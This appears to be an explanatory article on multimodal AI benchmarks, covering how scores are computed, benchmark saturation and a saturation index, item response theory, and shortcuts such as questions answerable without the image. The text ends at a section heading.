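# Benchmark saturation and the gap between synthetic and real-world performance in multimodal models

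## Multimodal benchmarks, synthetic data and saturation: the basic ideas

A **multimodal model** is an AI model that accepts images, video or sound as well as text. For example, it can read the total from a picture of a receipt. Researchers compare these models using **benchmarks**, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the top and nobody can reliably tell them apart. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, trace visual testing back to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs first presented in 2009, and find the same cycle throughout. A new test looks hard, the next generation of models does very well on it, and researchers start building a harder one.

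When models saturate a benchmark, they can often do only a tidy version of the job it is meant to test. Many benchmarks consist of clean, simplified or computer-generated material, and a model that excels on such material may do much worse on a crumpled receipt or a shaky video. *What We are Missing in Multimodal LLM Evaluation?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a discrepancy between impressive leaderboard scores and users' inconsistent experience, but does not measure it. Measuring the gap requires knowing how a score is produced, what kind of material it is based on, and whether the two scores being compared differ in anything besides realism.

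### From one question to a score

DocVQA, a benchmark for reading documents, includes an image of an old business letter. One question about it is "Mention the ZIP code written?", and the listed answer is 80202. To collect such items, Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar (*DocVQA*, 2020) had a remote worker write up to ten questions about a page and copy each answer word for word from it. A second worker answered the same questions without seeing the first worker's answers. Where no two answers agreed, the researchers corrected or dropped the item.

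At test time the model receives the image and the question, usually with an instruction to keep the answer short, and returns some text. A program then compares this text with the key. Under the strictest rule, exact match, an answer identical to the key earns one point and any other answer earns zero. DocVQA's main rule, average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS), is more lenient. It takes the number of single-character changes needed to turn the answer into the key, as a share of the length, and subtracts that share from one. If the key is 80202, an answer of 80203 has one character in five wrong and earns 0.8. An answer that is at least half wrong earns zero. The benchmark score is the average over all questions, and DocVQA's test set has 5,188 of them. Mathew and colleagues had volunteers answer the whole test set, and the same answers scored 94.36% by exact match and 98.1% by ANLS.

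*Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025) describes the scoring rules of several other benchmarks. For charts, a number within 5% of the reference answer counts as correct, except for years, because a 5% margin would allow an error of about a century in either direction.

None of these rules takes meaning into account. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that was asked "What airline is this?" about a photograph of a jet on a runway. Its answer, "Air France", was marked wrong because the key had "Airfrance". Scoring multiple-choice questions can go wrong earlier, since a program must first find the chosen option in the model's text. *JMMMU-Pro* (2025), which builds on an earlier Japanese benchmark called JMMMU, reports that the older benchmark's program often failed to do this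 on the long outputs of recent reasoning models, and picked an option at random whenever it failed. Those models therefore gained and lost some points by chance.

### Synthetic, simplified and authentic data

Benchmarks can contain several kinds of data. **Synthetic data** come from a program, a simulator or a generative model, such as a bar chart that a script draws from random numbers. **Authentic data** are things that people recorded or produced in ordinary life or work, such as a form in DocVQA that a tobacco company manager filled in during March 1998 to request fifty Camel shopping baskets. **Simplified data** lack some of the difficulties of ordinary material, such as clutter, blur or extra steps. ImageNet's photographs are an example, because its annotators looked at search results for a given word and confirmed whether the object was there, which favoured clear views of a single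 object. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj cite a finding that models lost 10% accuracy on ImageNet images with several objects.

These categories can overlap. "Synthetic" and "authentic" describe where the material came from, while "simplified" describes what someone removed from it, so a clean scan of a real letter is authentic in content and simplified in capture. The same is true of DocVQA as a whole, whose pages come from an archive of industry documents and span more than a century of typing, printing and handwriting. Mathew and colleagues picked the pages by hand and avoided most of the scans that the archive had reduced to pure black and white, because they did not want poor image quality to limit the models' performance. That was sensible for a test of reading and layout, but it means that a high DocVQA score is much stronger evidence about business paperwork captured on a good scanner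 than about the same paperwork photographed with a phone.

Synthetic images are not necessarily simple either. In *Auto-Comp*, Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026) had an image generator draw the same idea, such as a monitor to the left of a bicycle, once in a simplified form on a plain white background and once in a brightly lit photography studio.

### Why researchers build synthetic tests

An early argument for artificial images was that models could answer questions about natural ones without understanding them. A model may correctly answer "What covers the ground?" with "snow" just because people tend to ask about the ground when there is snow on it. Johnson, Li and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, compared this with Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people watching, and named their benchmark after the horse.

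CLEVR's images show three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. Each question corresponds to a small program. For "How many red things are there?", the program takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them. The software that draws the scene also stores a list of its contents, so running the program on that list gives the answer without human labelling. The software rejects questions that make no sense for the scene, such as one about "the cube to the right of the sphere" when several cubes qualify, and balances the answers so that guessing scores poorly. To check for leftover cues, Johnson and colleagues also trained a text-only baseline, a model that received the question but no image. It scored close to 12.5% on colour questions, which is chance with eight colours, but 42% on counting questions, so some cues remained.

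*FigureQA* (Kahou, Michalski and colleagues, 2017) applied the same method to charts. It paired generated line plots, bar graphs and pie charts with yes-or-no questions from fifteen templates ("Is X the maximum?", "Does X intersect Y?"), half with the answer yes and half no. The text-only baseline scored 50.01%, about the same as guessing. The best model at the time scored 72.40%, and human annotators scored 91.21% on a sample of the test set.

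The most obvious reason to generate data synthetically is cost. CLEVR has about a million questions and FigureQA has more than a million, which would be prohibitively expensive to produce with paid annotators. For comparison, *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026) notes that in web accessibility benchmarks, an expert needs several minutes to repair and re-render one page.

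The answers are also certain, even when people cannot verify them by eye. FigureQA's software calculated which of several curves was the smoothest, but in some images the difference was too small for a person to notice, and people answered this type of question correctly only 78% of the time.

A generator also lets researchers vary one factor at a time. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) used a physics simulator to make 1,404 pairs of test items for *TRAPSBench*. In some pairs, the first video shows the outcome of a collision and the second is identical except that an opaque wall hides the outcome, so the correct response to the second is that one cannot tell. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the sixteen models on the study's combined measure, answered about 63% of the first kind correctly and declined to answer about 49% of the second kind. Two existing real-world videos would differ in many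 other ways, so it would be hard to tell which difference caused a model's error.

The remaining reason is **contamination**, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. The survey of image-to-code generation notes that any real web page may well have been in the training data, and the strongest benchmarks in that field therefore rewrite each collected page as a fictional one with the same structure. Pramono and colleagues likewise see it as an advantage of simulated scenes that they are new by construction. New items protect against memorised answers, but a model can still be trained on similar ones, since the CLEVR and FigureQA generators are also public and anyone can use them to produce as many as they like.

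*VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022) points out that synthetic tests leave out the varied lighting, diverse objects and ambiguity of real photographs, and that CLEVR's questions are unlike those real users would ask. When they introduced CLEVR, Johnson and colleagues wrote that accuracy on it "is not an end goal in itself", since someone could hand-craft a system that did well on CLEVR but would be useless elsewhere. They recommended using it only alongside other datasets. Kahou and colleagues planned to move on to real scientific figures, as newer chart benchmarks have done.

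### Saturation, stagnation and the ceiling

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as **saturated** when the differences between the top models' scores are too small to be reliable and those scores are close to the highest the benchmark allows. It also turns this definition into a numerical index. Suppose that five models score between 94.0% and 94.6% on a test of 500 questions. The best and worst of them are only three questions apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the highest attainable score is about 95%, the test is saturated.

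If the same five models all scored between 41.0% and 41.6%, the ranking would be just as meaningless, but the task would clearly be unfinished. This is called **stagnation**. The models may share a weakness, or the test may be too small or noisy to detect real differences. A stagnant benchmark can become useful again when a new training method lets some models score higher than the rest.

The highest attainable score on a benchmark is its **ceiling**. It can lie below 100% because answer keys contain mistakes, but how far below is hard to establish. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) examined three models' answers to MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. On 134 questions, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, and the key named a different one. If the key were wrong in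 all 134 cases, a flawless model would score about 91%. But agreement between models doesn't prove the key wrong, because models often make the same mistakes. When two of the three were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases. Degtiarev and colleagues therefore treat the 134 questions as candidates for a human to check.

A benchmark's ceiling can be higher than human performance. People scored 91% on FigureQA, but software computed the answer key from the plotted numbers, so the ceiling must be close to 100%. If models pass the human level on such a test but their scores still differ, the benchmark remains useful.

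As Akhtar and colleagues stress, saturation is a sign of success when the test is valid and the top models score near the ceiling because they have mastered the skill. If every leading model can read a typed postcode off a clean scan, it matters little that the test can no longer rank them. The harm comes when people take the score as proof of some wider skill, such as reading postcodes wherever they occur.

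### Matched and unmatched comparisons

Testing for the wider skill requires a comparison, and some comparisons can prove much more than others. In an invented example, a model answers one question about each of 100 receipts, using clean scans, and gets 90 right. Someone then photographs the same receipts on a café table and asks the model the same questions, with the same instruction and grading rule. It gets 78 right. This is a **matched comparison** because only the images have changed. Apart from some run-to-run variation, the images therefore account for the 12-point drop.

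Suppose instead that the model scores 90% on the clean scans and 55% on a different benchmark of photographed receipts. This is an **unmatched comparison**, because the benchmarks differ in more than image type. The second also has questions that require adding up several lines, rather than reading only one, and its grading accepts only exact matches. Suppose further tests showed that using clean scans of the second set of receipts would recover 12 of the 35 points lost, and more lenient grading another 8. The remaining 15 would then be due to harder questions, and realism would explain only about a third of the drop. Without those tests, there is no way to divide the 35 points among the three causes.

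Grading alone can produce gaps as large as those people readily attribute to realism. Ye and colleagues reviewed answers that official scoring had marked wrong, covering six models on six benchmarks. They used a language model as judge and checked a sample of its verdicts against human reviewers' verdicts. On ST-VQA, which tests reading text in photographs, counting the acceptable answers as correct would have raised scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. On the machine-written questions of ChartQA, a chart benchmark where most answers are numbers, it would have changed almost nothing. A model could therefore score ten points lower on street signs than on charts even if it were equally good at both. The instruction given to the model also has to stay fixed, because harmless changes in its wording flipped between 6% and 23% of individual outcomes from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

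Even in an unmatched comparison, a 35-point drop shows that a high score on the first benchmark does not guarantee a high score on the second. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to let a model process expense claims, but it does not show what caused the drop or how to fix it.

Some benchmarks use matched designs, and the best of these allow stricter scoring. WildDoc, a document benchmark that *DocIntent* (2026) uses, has four images for each question, captured under different conditions. Besides ordinary accuracy, it has a consistency score, which gives a model credit only if it answers correctly on all four images. Other designs are only partly matched. In Auto-Comp, the picture in the photography studio has a more elaborate caption than the picture on the white background, so a difference in accuracy between the two could come from either the scene or the caption.

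## How saturation is detected

If the five best models on a benchmark score between 90% and 93%, whether the benchmark is saturated depends partly on how many questions it has. A three-point gap is meaningful on a test of 2,500 questions but could easily be due to chance on a test of 50. Akhtar and colleagues therefore compare the gap between the top models with the variation expected from chance, and convert the result to a saturation index between 0 and 1.

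### The saturation index, step by step

The index uses only the best score (s₁), the fifth-best score (s₅) and the number of questions (n). Akhtar and colleagues used the top five models because most of the leaderboards they collected had results for five to seven recent, capable models. A smaller group makes the result unstable, and a larger one may include outdated models.

Suppose the best model scores 93% and the fifth 90% on 2,500 questions. Each score depends partly on which questions were chosen, so another 2,500 of the same kind would have produced a slightly different one. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For the best model it is √(0.93 × 0.07/2,500), or about half a percentage point.

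Akhtar and colleagues replace n in this formula with an "effective" number of questions, the square root of n. A test of 2,500 questions then counts as if it had 50, and the standard errors grow to 3.61 points for the best model and 4.24 points for the fifth. The standard error of the difference between the two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here 5.57 points.

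Dividing the gap by this error gives R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE = 3/5.57 = 0.54. The last step computes S = exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the error. In the example, S is about 0.75.

Akhtar and colleagues sort the values of S into five bins. The right-hand column below follows from the formula and shows the gap between first and fifth place in each bin.

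| Saturation | S | Gap, in standard errors (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.9 or more | up to 0.32 |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 |
| Very low | below 0.01 | above 2.15 |

The example falls in the "high" bin, as does LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with an S of 0.77. S is 0.92 for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%. It is only 0.22 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert questions on which 11.4 points separate first place from fifth.

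These values depend heavily on the square root. If the example used all 2,500 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 0.79 points, R would be 3.8, and S would be about 0.0000005, so the leaderboard would go from highly saturated to not saturated at all. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest ones would have looked unsaturated almost regardless of the scores. The textbook formula also covers only chance in the choice of questions, not other sources of variation such as the wording of the instruction. This is a reason to use a larger error, but not a reason to choose the square root over any other correction.

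### A current multimodal leaderboard

MMMU Pro is a benchmark of university-level questions with images, covering 30 subjects from art to medicine. Vals AI, a company that runs its own tests of models, uses a version with about 1,700 multiple-choice questions for its *MMMU Pro* leaderboard. On 1 September 2026, the top five models were Claude Fable 5.1 (90.64%), Claude Opus 5 (89.88%), Claude Fable 5 (89.31%), Gemini 3.8 Flash (89.08%) and Gemini 3.7 Flash (88.96%). Vals AI considers the benchmark saturated, so it no longer tests new releases on it.

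The following values of S come from applying the formula to the published scores and are not Vals AI's or Akhtar and colleagues' own figures. Using the square root of 1,700, about 41, as the number of questions gives a standard error of the difference of 6.7 points. The gap between first and fifth place is 1.68 points, so R is 0.25 and S is 0.94, or very high saturation. With the full 1,700 questions, the standard error is 1.04 points, R is 1.62 and S is 0.07, or low saturation. Vals AI estimates the uncertainty at about one point per score, which is much closer to the second standard error than to the first.

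Either calculation supports the decision to retire the test. Even with the full n, the gap is smaller than 1.96 standard errors, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. No newer model has a clear lead either. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis, another independent evaluator, listed GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88% on its *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page. The two companies run the test differently, so their lists cannot be merged, but both show the best models clustered around 90%.

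### Where the index misleads

The formula has no separate term for the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score instead, so the top model is at the ceiling by definition. Five models tied at 20% would therefore get an S of 1. LiveBench, a text benchmark with regularly updated questions, has an S of 0.99 although the top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation.

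The formula is even slightly biased in the wrong direction, because s(1 − s) is largest when s is 50%. On 2,500 questions, a three-point gap gives an S of 0.91 when the scores are 53% and 50%, but 0.75 when they are 93% and 90%, so the benchmark with far more room for improvement is rated as more saturated.

The bins also fit poorly with ordinary significance testing. A gap of 1.96 standard errors gives an S of only about 0.02, so a benchmark can count as having low saturation even when its top models are statistically indistinguishable. The square root of n has the opposite effect. On a test of 2,500 questions, it makes the standard error seven times larger, so a gap of up to 4.2 ordinary standard errors still falls in the "high" bin. How far the two effects cancel out depends on the number of questions.

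Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their choices matter by recalculating the index for 60 benchmarks. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated changed little, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order), but the bins were much less stable. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same bin. That share was 23.3% when they ignored the number of questions and 18.3% when they used the full number. Most of the others moved only to a neighbouring bin. The index is therefore a fair way to compare how compressed two benchmarks are at the top, but it is unreliable for declaring a particular benchmark saturated.

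### Comparing models on the same questions

Models tested on the same benchmark answer the same questions and tend to struggle with the same ones, but the index treats their scores as independent. Degtiarev and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong on an MMStar question, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases. When they shuffled the answers across questions to estimate how often this would happen by chance, the figure fell to 26–27%.

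Two models are easier to tell apart when they tend to find the same questions hard. Suppose that model A gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 880. If the scores were independent, the two-point gap would be only 1.4 standard errors, which is not significant. But suppose both models were right on 870 questions and both were wrong on 90. On the other 40, A alone was right on 30 and B alone on 10. If the models were equally good, each of those 40 questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 450 times. By this method, called McNemar's test, the same two-point gap is significant.

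The index ignores this pairing, so it usually overstates how hard it is to separate the top models. Outsiders can rarely correct for that, because leaderboards tend to publish only totals. Vals AI's page, for example, gives one accuracy figure per model, so readers can't tell whether Claude Fable 5.1's lead on MMMU Pro is significant under a paired test. The necessary data exist. Degtiarev and colleagues note that every evaluation run already records an answer to each question, but leaderboards reduce those records to a single score.

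On a long enough benchmark, a paired test can detect a difference between models of a fifth of a point, which may be too small to matter. It also doesn't measure how close the models are to the ceiling.

### What 60 text benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues used the index to study why some benchmarks saturate sooner than others. Of their 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high. This count depends on the exponent in the formula, since changing it moves most benchmarks into a different bin. The comparisons between kinds of benchmark are more trustworthy because they depend mainly on how the benchmarks rank.

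Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Saturation was high or very high in 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but when all the properties were analyzed together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. A likely reason for the effect of age is that developers spend years improving their models against the same fixed benchmark, although the data cannot prove this. After taking age into account, Akhtar and colleagues found no significant link between saturation and popularity, as measured by citations and appearances in companies' technical reports.

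Benchmarks with more questions had lower saturation, partly because the formula for S includes the number of questions, n, so adding questions lowers S even if every score stays the same. Still, a test meant to separate closely matched models needs enough questions to do so.

Some common safeguards showed no clear benefit. Benchmarks with private test sets, whose questions developers cannot see, were about as saturated as public ones, but only 4 of the 60 were private, which is too few to rule out even a sizeable advantage. The evidence on answer format is better because 28 benchmarks offer a fixed set of answers and 31 require a free response. These two groups were similar in age, and their saturation did not differ meaningfully.

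This last result is compatible with an experiment on multimodal models by a team at the data company DatologyAI. In *DatBench*, Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed the answer options from AI2D, a benchmark of school science diagrams, so that models had to write their own answers. The average accuracy of 27 models fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. Removing the options takes away lucky guesses and creates room for improvement, but models can later improve until their scores converge again.

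Expert-written benchmarks looked more durable than crowdsourced ones, and several had stayed unsaturated for years, including BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were also older on average, so the effect of expertise is hard to separate from that of age. Age explains most of the apparent advantage of multilingual benchmarks, which were 33 months old on average, compared with 49 months for English-only ones.

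Benchmarks made by filling in fixed templates, as CLEVR and FigureQA are, were not significantly more saturated than the rest. Fully synthetic benchmarks had low saturation, but they were recent and may not have had time to saturate.

All 60 benchmarks are text-only, because Akhtar and colleagues excluded multimodal ones to isolate effects related to language. Their formula works for any benchmark with an accuracy score, and the point about the number of questions applies to images as much as to text, but their percentages do not carry over to multimodal benchmarks. There is also little reason to assume that benchmarks built from synthetic charts or simulated street scenes saturate like those built from synthetic text questions, since generating an image involves choices about fonts, lighting or camera angle that have no equivalent in text.

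### Score curves and human baselines

People often judge saturation by eye, from a graph of the best score over time. On Vals AI's MMMU Pro leaderboard, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 64.0% and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 87.5%. By September 2026 the best score was 90.6%. Progress slowed from 23.5 points in fifteen months to about 3 points in the next ten.

Some flattening is inevitable because no score can exceed 100%, so a fairer measure of progress is the share of remaining errors that newer models eliminate. Between GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate fell by about two thirds, from 36.0% to 12.5%. Between Gemini 3 Pro and the best score in September 2026, it fell by only a quarter, to 9.4%. Progress on this test therefore slowed even by the fairer measure.

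The curve alone does not show why. Wrong answer keys may be holding scores down, the remaining questions may require a skill that recent training has not improved, or the leading models may really have become equally good. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, says that the gap between top models in general is shrinking and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost closed. If that is right, even a perfect test would give the top models similar scores.

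Evaluators also commonly compare model scores with human performance. For MMMU Pro, Vals AI cites scores of 76.2% for the weakest human experts and 88.6% for the strongest, and notes that the leading models score slightly higher than the strongest experts. However, the human scores come from research on the original MMMU, which was revised to create MMMU Pro by removing shortcuts and guessing strategies. The humans and models were therefore tested on different versions of the benchmark, and a two-point lead over the best experts is too small to mean much.

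MMMU Pro also stayed useful after models reached human level. OpenAI's o1 scored 77.4%, just above the weakest experts, and scores have since risen by another 13 points. Akhtar and colleagues leave human baselines out of their definition of saturation partly for this reason, and also because such baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured. Human baselines are more useful for interpreting a score, for instance to show that a model reads medical images about as well as a particular group of doctors under the same conditions.

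### Which questions still separate models

A benchmark's total score can hide how many of its questions barely separate models any more. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, pooled 23,250 questions from 18 multimodal benchmarks and gave each question eight times to each of 12 models of varying strength. On 49.7% of the questions, average accuracy was above 90%. Such questions take time and money to run but barely affect the ranking. The proportion varied widely between benchmarks. After removing questions that models could answer without the image, Yuan and colleagues found that 74.1% of the remaining questions in CountBench, a test of counting objects, were above the 90% threshold, compared with none in ZeroBench, a set of deliberately extreme visual puzzles.

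Yuan and colleagues then removed questions that were easy, did not need the image, or had faulty answers or grading, which left 7,262. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 grew from 10.3 points to 19.5. They report that the set's ability to discriminate between models rose by 78%, as measured by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average. Most of that increase comes from the lower average. The standard deviation, recalculated from the published scores, grew by about 20%.

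**Item response theory**, a method from educational testing, defines more precisely what makes a question informative. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes the two standard versions. In the simpler one, each model has an ability *θ* and each question has an easiness *β*. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer, then ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *θ* + *β*. The second also gives each question a discrimination *a*, so that ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *aθ* + *β*. The larger *a* is, the more a difference in ability changes the chance of a correct answer.

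Two models with abilities of 0.5 and −0.5 have 82% and 18% chances of correctly answering a question with a = 3 and β = 0, so their answers are good evidence of which is better. If a is only 0.3, the chances are 54% and 46%, and the answers are mostly noise. With a = 1 and β = 5, the chances are 99.6% and 98.9%. This last question discriminates reasonably well in principle but is too easy for both models. It would still be useful for testing much weaker ones.

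Both versions assume that the stronger model has the better chance on every question. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions* relaxes this assumption by placing models and questions on a shared map, where the distance between a model and a question affects the model's chance of success. Two models with the same overall ability can then have different strengths, which a tie at the top of a leaderboard would not show.

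Joshi and colleagues estimate that fitting these formulas reliably requires evaluations of hundreds of diverse models. They had only 27, so they used a simpler measure, the point-biserial correlation, which compares success on one question with overall performance. Suppose four models have overall scores of 40%, 50%, 70% and 80%. A question that only the two strongest answer correctly has a correlation of about 0.95. If only the weakest and strongest answer it correctly, the correlation is zero. If only the two weakest do, it is about −0.95, which suggests that the question is flawed or that the weaker models have seen it before.

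Joshi and colleagues added up these correlations to measure a benchmark's total discriminative power. For document reading, the best 40% of the questions supplied about 90% of the total, and a random 40% supplied less than half as much. The total was highest with about 75% of the questions, because many of the rest had negative correlations. Their final collection, drawn from 33 datasets, runs 13 times faster on average than the originals. On general visual questions, scores that had clustered between 65% and 80% now ranged from 10% to 65%. Much of that change probably comes from an earlier step, in which they discarded 72% of these questions because models could answer them without the image.

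They also criticise the common practice of checking whether a shortened benchmark ranks models in the same order as the full one. When the models range from very weak to very strong, almost any set of questions will reproduce the order, and in their tests random subsets soon did so. The objection applies to MMGist. Yuan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the original and filtered questions, but their 27 models range from small open ones to the largest commercial systems. Near the top, where saturation matters most, GPT-5 fell from fifth place to eighth after filtering.

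DatBench has a similar weakness. With only 27 models, a question can have a high correlation partly by luck, and selecting the questions with the highest correlations will include some of these. The models are also all small, with one to ten billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so questions that separate them may be trivial for a frontier model. A question that all 27 fail has no discriminative power by this measure, even though it may separate frontier models. To allow for this, Joshi and colleagues reserved up to 20% of each subset for questions that every model had failed but that a stronger model, GPT-5.2, had judged to be clear and to have a correct reference answer. They expect to have to repeat the selection as models improve.

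A multimodal benchmark question can also separate models for the wrong reason. If its wording gives away most of the answer, it may distinguish good language models from bad ones but measure very little about vision. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026) addresses this by splitting each question's difficulty and discrimination into a basic part and parts due to the image, the text, and the combination of the two. Estimating these parts requires running the models with the image alone, the text alone, and both together.

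The answer still depends on which models are tested. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a graph of a nerve signal, which requires both the graph and the text. If most of the models tested are bad at reading charts, they will fail it, and their failures will reflect that weakness more than what the question requires. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine the models' answers with a separate estimate, made from the question itself, of how much information the image and the text each contain. To test the method, they mixed real questions with an equal number of spoiled ones, made by swapping images or text between questions, and selected a small subset from the mixture. Their subsets reproduced the original ranking of models better than those chosen by earlier methods. Joshi and colleagues consider this rank-order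 check too easy to pass, but Zhang and colleagues also had people label 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks by whether they required the image, the text or both. Their method matched these labels better than the alternatives did.

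## High scores without the intended skill

A **shortcut** is a pattern in a test that lets a model answer correctly without the skill being tested, such as wording that gives away the answer. Shortcuts inflate scores and can also hide the effect of realism, because a model that doesn't need the picture will score about the same when the picture is worse.

### Right answers without the picture

The simplest shortcut is world knowledge. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (Chen, Li et al., 2024) gives the example of a benchmark question that comes with an image but asks "What is the capital of Nebraska?" Any model that knows American geography can answer "Lincoln" without the image. If the question had asked for the capital of the highlighted area, the model would first have had to identify the state from the image.

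Other questions contain their own answers, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" Answer options can give subtler clues, because people often write wrong options by changing one thing about the right answer. For example, a question about a chest X-ray might offer pneumonia in the left lung, pneumonia in the right lung, fluid in the left lung, and a broken rib. The second option differs from the first only in the side, and the third only in the finding, so the first is the best guess for someone who has never seen the X-ray.

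A third shortcut is a lopsided set of answers. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that "2" is the correct answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding based on videos of indoor scenes. Some questions in CV-Bench ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one.

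When a question comes with several images, one of them may be enough to answer it. If the task is to judge whether two photographs both show a drum, and the first doesn't, the second is irrelevant.

Finally, contamination lets a model reproduce answers from its training data. Chen and colleagues tested for this by withholding the images and comparing multimodal models' scores with those of their underlying language models. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without the images, while its underlying language model, Mixtral, scored 25.7%. They took the 17.9-point difference as a sign that MMMU questions had leaked into the multimodal training data. However, Mixtral scored 35.1% when they first gave it two worked examples to discourage refusals and set the answer format. About half of the difference may therefore have come from how the models responded to the prompt.

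Ordinary training does little to discourage models from ignoring images. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), a model that does so performs almost as well on the standard training objective as one that uses the image, and the training data never include a question whose image is missing.

### Withholding the image

The usual check is a text-only baseline, in which the model gets the text of each question but not the image. Chen and colleagues gave the text of six benchmarks to eight language models, and 57.2% of the questions in ScienceQA and 46.2% of those in AI2D were answered correctly by at least six of the models.

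They then used the same check to build MMStar. They discarded every candidate question that more than two of the eight language models could answer, and people chose 1,500 of the rest by hand. The best model in 2024, a version of GPT-4V, scored 57.1%. MMMU-Pro, from the same year, also began by removing MMMU questions that text-only models could answer.

MMStar's filter still seems to work against small models. Degtiarev and colleagues tested three of them with and without the images and found that average accuracy was the same on 303 of the 1,500 questions, or 20.2%. Most of these ties are weak evidence that the models can answer without the image. When the researchers shuffled the text-only results across questions, 17.0% still tied. All three models failed both with and without the image on 164 of the 303 questions, and all three succeeded without it on only 26.

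Frontier models did much better on the text of MMMU-Pro. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested them on its 1,730 questions without the images. GPT-5.1 answered 48% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 50% and Gemini 3 Pro 45%. A filter can only remove questions that models could answer when it was applied, and later models know more. But the leading models now score about 90% with the images, so the images must contribute a good deal.

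Across six benchmarks, three of them medical, Asadi and colleagues found that four frontier models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. This percentage overstates what the models get from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) uses a corrected version:

(accuracy without the image − chance) / (accuracy with the image − chance)

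GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% on MMMU-Pro with the images and about 48% without them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, and the model kept 45% of its accuracy above that level.

In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on six video benchmarks without giving it the videos. The last two columns are derived from their scores.

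| Benchmark | Chance | Without video | With video | Share kept | Share kept, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 47.6% | 80.6% | 59% | 45% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 49.4% | 74.7% | 66% | 32% |
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% | 46% | 30% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 40.4% | 84.1% | 48% | 26% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 26.7% | 68.2% | 39% | 25% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 37.8% | 82.6% | 46% | 12% |

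Correcting for guessing changes the order of the benchmarks by how much they depend on video. QBench-Video looks the least dependent before the correction but not after it, because its short lists of options make guessing easy. Perception Test and NExT-QA look alike before the correction, but afterwards the text accounts for far less of the score on Perception Test than on NExT-QA.

A high text-only score shows that the benchmark total reflects more than vision. It doesn't show that the model ignored the image when given one, since a model that could have guessed "Lincoln" may still have checked the map. It also doesn't show which shortcut the model used, so Piercy and colleagues decline to infer memorisation from these results.

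Low text-only scores can also mislead, because some models refuse to answer. In Degtiarev and colleagues' audit, 67.5% of GPT-5 nano's replies contained no readable choice without the images, compared with 10.3% with them. Instructions also affect scores. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left the image out without saying so. They suspect that a model that assumes an image exists draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark, but acknowledge that this is an inference. A model told to guess may also just be more cautious.

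#### Removing the questions that models can guess

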